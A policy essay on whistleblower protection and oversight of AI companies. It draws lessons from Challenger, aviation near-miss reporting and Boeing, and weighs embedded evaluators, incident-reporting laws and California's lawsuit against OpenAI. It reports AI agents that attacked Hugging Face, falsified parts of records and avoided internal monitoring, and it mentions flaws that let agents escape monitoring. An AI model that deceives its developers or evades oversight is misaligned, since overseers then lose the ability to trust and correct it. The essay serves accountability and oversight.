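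Still, the study suggests that an agency can cheaply get more warnings by showing publicly that it acts on them. California's attorney general could do this in his annual reports on AI whistleblowers. This would work best if employees knew what to report. In the study, only tips on the same subject as the press release increased noticeably, probably because workers had learned from the release what counted as a violation.

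### The warnings before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets had let hot gas escape. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching because cold rubber seals poorly. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F, and the forecast was far below that.

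NASA managers challenged the Thiokol engineers' advice not to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the dispute and would very probably have postponed the launch if they had.

The engineers also had better evidence than they presented. They concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which had happened in both warm and cool weather. The commission looked at all the flights. Seals had suffered heat damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

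35 / 10,626 ≈ 0.3%

Nobody made this calculation on the night. An AI tester in a similar position should therefore report the tests a model passed as well as those it failed, since the comparison may persuade people.

The case is in some ways an argument for whistleblowing, because a phone call to the right official might have saved seven lives. But the engineers had only a few hours, and no law or reward would have helped them work out whom to call. They needed a rule requiring serious technical objections to go straight to whoever made the final decision. The leaders who restarted OpenAI's hacking evaluations in July 2026 also did not know what some of their colleagues had seen.

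### Why NASA offers pilots limited immunity

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived, but that airline had warned only its own pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking pilots to report such near misses. Many pilots did not trust the FAA because it could also suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA has no power to punish pilots. It removes names and other identifying details, warns the industry about hazards, and publishes the anonymised reports for researchers. It has received about two million reports.

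The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend his licence for breaking a rule if he reports it to NASA within ten days, though it may still record the violation. This protection does not apply if he acted deliberately, committed a crime, had an accident or lacked the necessary competence, or if the FAA has found him in violation during the previous five years.

Immunity makes sense because the person who knows most about a near miss is often the person who caused it. That person will probably keep quiet if reporting it would mean losing their licence. The limits on immunity stop reckless pilots from using the system to escape punishment.

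Many AI incidents also begin with an honest mistake, such as when an engineer misconfigures a test environment and lets a model reach the internet. A similar system could encourage the engineer to report the mistake before someone at another company repeats it. But anonymity would be much weaker than in aviation. Any of thousands of pilots could have filed a report about a misread chart, whereas a report about hundreds of escaped agents could come from only a few companies, and their staff would quickly work out which. A neutral body might therefore have to keep the full report to itself and share only the technical lesson with the other companies.

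### Boeing

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Four months before the first crash, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, emailed the head of the 737 programme to recommend stopping production. He thought exhausted workers under pressure to meet the schedule were making dangerous mistakes, but the company kept the factory running.

Investigators traced the crashes mainly to flight-control software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, not to errors in the factory. Pierson was right that the company was putting its schedule before safety, but he had not identified this fault. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack were in a similar position. General warnings like these justify an investigation, but they seldom contain enough detail to direct it.

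Fear can also affect staff whose job is to find problems. The FAA lets some Boeing employees check aircraft on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey of these employees, which a congressional committee later published, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, and Boeing urged employees to speak up. It said it received over 500% more internal reports in the next two months than in the same period of 2023. Many employees had presumably been keeping quiet before, since its aircraft had not worsened enough in a year to explain the increase. A group of experts reported to the FAA in February 2024 that some staff still doubted whether the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

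### What carries over to AI

In accounting, healthcare and aircraft manufacturing, insiders often learn of problems first and often suffer for reporting them. This is the most transferable finding, and nothing about AI companies suggests they would be an exception. There is also evidence that employees report more when they expect an official to act, which seems likely to hold in AI companies too.

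The finding about whistleblowers' careers probably does not apply to AI companies. False Claims Act whistleblowers could usually find another employer, and 35% of those Dey and colleagues followed changed industry. An AI safety researcher has far fewer employers to choose from, and her equity can be worth far more than the $6,500 a year those whistleblowers typically lost.

The studies of tips and rewards also assume that somebody has broken a rule. A workplace inspector can measure whether a guard rail is too low, but experts do not agree on how much a model can help with a weapon before it is too dangerous to release. An official may therefore receive an accurate report about an AI model and have no standard to judge it by.

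Fraud also differs from catastrophic risk in how quickly a warning must be acted on. A fraud investigation can take years and still recover the stolen money, but no court could reverse a pandemic. The three rewarded fraud cases that had been settled when Dyck and colleagues wrote had taken five to ten years. For catastrophic risks, the Challenger case and the pilots' reporting system are therefore better guides than the fraud studies, even though they provide less data.

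### Paying AI insiders

Neither California's SB 53 nor the federal AI whistleblower bill offers whistleblowers a reward. Existing reward programmes might cover a few cases. An employee could seek an SEC award if her company had lied to investors about its safety tests, or sue under the False Claims Act if the company had lied about those tests to sell a model to the government.

In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal exports of AI chips a share of the resulting fines. This is a sensible use of the SEC's model, because smuggling is clearly illegal and investigators can trace the buyer, the seller and the shipment.

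Rewarding an engineer who reports a danger also has a precedent. In 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer, told the American road-safety regulator about faulty engines. The regulator paid him more than $24 million from the company's penalties, but not until 2021.

California's fines are too small to work in the same way. On the same assumptions as before, the engineer who sees a 10% chance of losing $1.7 million in equity if she speaks would need a guaranteed payment of about $290,000 just to make up for that risk. A 30% share of SB 53's maximum fine is $300,000, which would barely be enough even if she were certain to get it. If she thought she had only a one-in-five chance of being paid, the reward would have to be about $2.5 million, which would require a fine of more than $8 million.

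Paying whistleblowers a share of fines also rewards reports made after a violation over reports that prevent one. Suppose the biologist reports the skipped weapons test and the company runs it before the release. She may have prevented a disaster, but there may be no fine to share. If she waited until the company had released the model illegally, she could be paid. The SEC discourages such waiting by cutting awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in 2025, but it cannot reward a report that prevents the violation.

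Legislators could pay for warnings in other ways:

| Design | Where the money comes from | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fines | The company that broke the law | Other industries have tested it | Pays nothing for a legal danger or a prevented violation |
| Fixed prize | A levy on all frontier developers | Can reward an early warning | Officials must decide what a prevented disaster was worth |
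| Replacement of lost pay and equity | The same levy, or donors | Removes a reason for silence without offering a profit | Gives no extra reason to speak |

Replacing losses seems the best of these for catastrophic risks. If ten companies each paid $5 million a year into a fund, it could replace $1.7 million in equity for 29 people annually, which is probably more than enough. The fund should pay only if the employee had reasonable grounds for her report and lost money because of it. Otherwise people about to lose their jobs anyway would have a reason to invent a concern.

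Higher rewards for reporting fraud did not mainly produce meritless lawsuits, which is mildly encouraging given critics' objection that rewards attract worthless reports. But fraud whistleblowers had to file a case in court, usually with a lawyer. An AI agency that let people claim a reward by filling in an online form might receive far more worthless reports.

Rewards could also lead people to bypass the colleagues who can fix a problem fastest. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan, who argue that very large payouts can discourage communication inside a company and so delay repairs. Dey and colleagues found no such effect, though the reward increases they studied were modest. An agency could reduce this risk by paying the same amount to people who tell their company first.

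Rewards also worsen the problem of leaked secrets, because an employee hoping for millions has a reason to copy as many files as possible. A reward programme should therefore pay for describing where the evidence is, and refuse to pay anyone who takes model weights or dangerous biological details out of the company.

Finally, legislators would have to decide whether people whose job is to find problems should be eligible for awards for reporting them. The SEC excludes compliance staff and auditors, with some exceptions, because companies already pay them to find misconduct. The same rule in AI would exclude many of the safety testers who are most likely to know about a catastrophic risk. Compensation for losses largely avoids this problem, because a tester who gets back the equity she lost does not profit from reporting.

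## Can outside evaluators and compulsory reporting replace whistleblowers?

Employees would have less need to risk their careers if outsiders could learn about dangers in other ways. A company can let independent experts examine its models, the law can require it to report accidents, and officials can demand its records. Companies and governments tried all three in 2026, so there is now some evidence of how much each can uncover.

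### What evaluators may see and publish

Until recently, external evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release. In June 2026, for instance, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account of the results. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development.

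After the attack, OpenAI let three researchers into its offices to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the visit in unusual detail. The researchers planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use.

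The extra visits mattered because the researchers had doubts about how OpenAI had put together the data. They pointed out that the set of transcripts was incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied a fuller one. They ended up with more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. This was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on other AI agents, which often made mistakes. They still found that the agents they were studying had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. An employee who stumbled on one falsified record could not have worked out that figure alone.

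OpenAI limited the researchers to events between 26 June and 13 July, and excluded its own investigation and the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training. The two employees' emails about poor monitoring fell outside these limits.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers could say whether these cuts mattered, and they wrote that, apart from the cuts they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that they knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stood by their findings.

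During the same weeks, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. Hindustan Times adds that OpenAI redacted some of the findings, according to METR. The evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions independently, so readers cannot tell how much is missing. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

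Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is more generous. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the model's design). Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what was redacted.

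The exception for architecture is a significant gap because it covers the less transparent designs that OpenAI's three dismissed researchers raised concerns about. METR could probably detect the effects of such a design by testing the model, but an employee who read the plans would know about it much sooner.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than it gives METR. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* notes that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is too favorable to Anthropic, because the company chose METR, whereas a bank cannot choose its inspectors or end their stay.

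### OpenAI's four assessors

In September Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms fall short of employee-like access, as two of the agreements show.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's publication rules in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

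That rule would stop Apollo from publishing office gossip as fact. The rules about who may talk are harder to defend. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to talk to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to raise a concern confidentially would therefore lose her anonymity almost at once. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that the industry has no agreed standards yet.

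Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve each of them, and they cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was one of those. But Transluce can take complaints directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings. Employees who use OpenAI's hotline have no guarantee that their complaints will reach the committee.

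Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The objection is fair, although a company does need to screen visitors for conflicts of interest and security risks. Mowshowitz makes the more damaging criticism that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. If a biologist at OpenAI knew that managers had skipped a promised test for weapons risks, all four assessors could do their work well and still not find out.

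### Reports that the law requires

Evaluators come by invitation, but some reports are compulsory, such as those on "critical safety incidents" under California's SB 53. Kodama and Chen list what counts:

- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model;
- a catastrophic risk that actually causes harm;
- unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls.

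The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it counted as deception under the law. The agents did falsify some records, but the law excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception. The agents were being tested on hacking, so the exclusion may not apply, though a company's lawyers could dispute that.

The 15-day reporting period also starts only when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI realised on 20 July that it was responsible, which would have given it until 4 August. If someone had recognised the events of late May as a critical incident, the deadline would have fallen in June. A reporting law therefore depends on employees noticing incidents and managers classifying them correctly.

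Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The San Francisco engineer, whose company runs hundreds of agents on an untested model, complains that it made no such assessment, so the company would have no summary to send.

European deadlines are mostly shorter. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the AI Act, must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. They must later explain the cause and their response. The code also requires them to have independent external evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one or safer, and recommends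 giving the evaluators at least 20 business days before release. Meta has not signed, so it must show another way that it complies with the act.

Illinois will go further by making audits compulsory from 2028. An evaluator typically studies what a model does, while an auditor checks whether a company did what it was supposed to do. An auditor could ask for the result of the biologist's test and discover that there wasn't one. But companies will train several more generations of models before the first of these audits.

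The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains a similar idea but does not compel companies to follow it. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the accord on 29 September 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary statement of principles, and President Trump called it "morally binding".

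The accord may have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. But if OpenAI cancelled the assessments next year, nobody could fine it for breaking the accord. If it had put the same promise in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine it for each violation.

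### California's suit against OpenAI

An official who doubts a company's reports can investigate. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. He sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had created a public nuisance and misled people about how safely it tested its models. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, he wants a court to order the company to test and develop its models safely.

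The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It also alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications.

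No court has tested these claims, and the state makes them "based on information and belief", meaning it believes them but has not yet had to prove them. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* includes a reply from OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, who said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also complained that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had found.

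If the state is right, its investigation has already produced a number that no evaluator had published. The number is hard to interpret without the details, because "losing control" might mean an attack on another company or an agent briefly opening a forbidden web page, and 80 incidents of the second kind would be much less alarming. The lawsuit could settle this, because the state's lawyers can question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask a judge to order the company to hand over documents, but that may take years.

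When Bonta's office announced the subpoena, it invited anyone with information about such incidents to come forward, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that it did so again when it sued. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of losing control of AI. Bonta has the power to demand documents, but he evidently still thinks he needs people who know which ones to demand.

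### What outsiders still need from staff

A tip from an employee can lead an auditor to a violation that random checks would probably miss. Suppose a company's safety framework requires 500 tests a year, and managers secretly skip one. An auditor who checks 25 tests at random has a 5% chance of finding the skipped one, and would need to check 450 to have a 90% chance. If an employee tells the auditor which test to ask about, one check is enough. Auditors can improve their odds by starting with the most dangerous subjects, but they can do this only for dangers they have thought of.

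Evaluators who already have access also depend on what employees say. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, it drew some of its evidence from interviews with key employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also criticised OpenAI for not letting any of its four assessors read the internal Slack messages in which staff discuss their work.

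Outside evaluators can often prove problems that an employee can only allege. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring had no easy way to measure the problem. METR and Redwood later examined the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from OpenAI's more powerful agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. The evaluators also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. The employees may have had different faults in mind, but these results make their warning considerably more credible.

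An evaluator's opinion can also prevent a false alarm. If an employee thinks a model is hiding its reasoning, an evaluator with access to the model can run it a thousand times and measure how often it does. The employee can then drop the matter or raise it with much better evidence. This is a good reason to let employees talk to evaluators privately, as METR proposed in October.

### Do the October dismissals discourage such contact?

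OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made these conversations less likely. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) notes that OpenAI dismissed them two days after signing the accord. Koch and his two co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but the timing is a matter of record. Tomek Korbak's job had included talking to METR, so his former colleagues may well decide that doing so is dangerous.

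OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it dismissed the three for breaking rules on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". It added that it already works with outside safety organisations. Even if both statements are true, the dismissals could still frighten people who don't know which conversations broke the rules.

Clear rules would reduce the fear, and Korbak has asked for them. Employees on OpenAI's approved list know they may talk, but the company writes the list, and the person who knows about a skipped test may not be on it. Anthropic has taken a better approach by encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, except on a few forbidden subjects.

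Even at Anthropic, employees who talk to evaluators rely on the company's permission rather than on the law, because SB 53 does not protect disclosures to evaluators. Legislators could protect these disclosures too, but companies might then invite fewer evaluators or choose less inquisitive ones. The change would therefore work best where the law requires an audit, as it will in Illinois.

Outside evaluators and compulsory reporting cannot yet replace whistleblowers, but they could make whistleblowers' warnings more credible and easier to act on. The table compares what each mechanism can reveal.

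| Mechanism | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | How it depends on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower | A skipped test, an ignored warning or a hidden incident, sometimes before any harm | Anything she has not seen; often she cannot prove how serious it is | She must notice the problem and accept the risk of speaking |
| Evaluator invited by the company | How a model behaves, how often, and whether safeguards work | Matters outside the agreed scope, and whatever the company may redact | Staff supply the data and point out what is missing |
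| Compulsory incident report | Accidents that meet the legal definition, within days | Dangers that have not yet led to an incident, and incidents that nobody recognised | Someone must notice the incident and classify it correctly |
| Compulsory audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Whether the company did what it was supposed to do | Dangers that no rule or promise covers | A hint tells the auditor where to look |
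| White House accord | Whatever the signatories choose to show an outside auditor | Anything they prefer to withhold | Staff may be the only ones who know that a company has broken its word |
| Attorney general's investigation | Internal records and sworn testimony, if a court enforces the demands | Records that nobody knows to ask for; much of the rest may come too late | Insiders can identify the right documents and witnesses |
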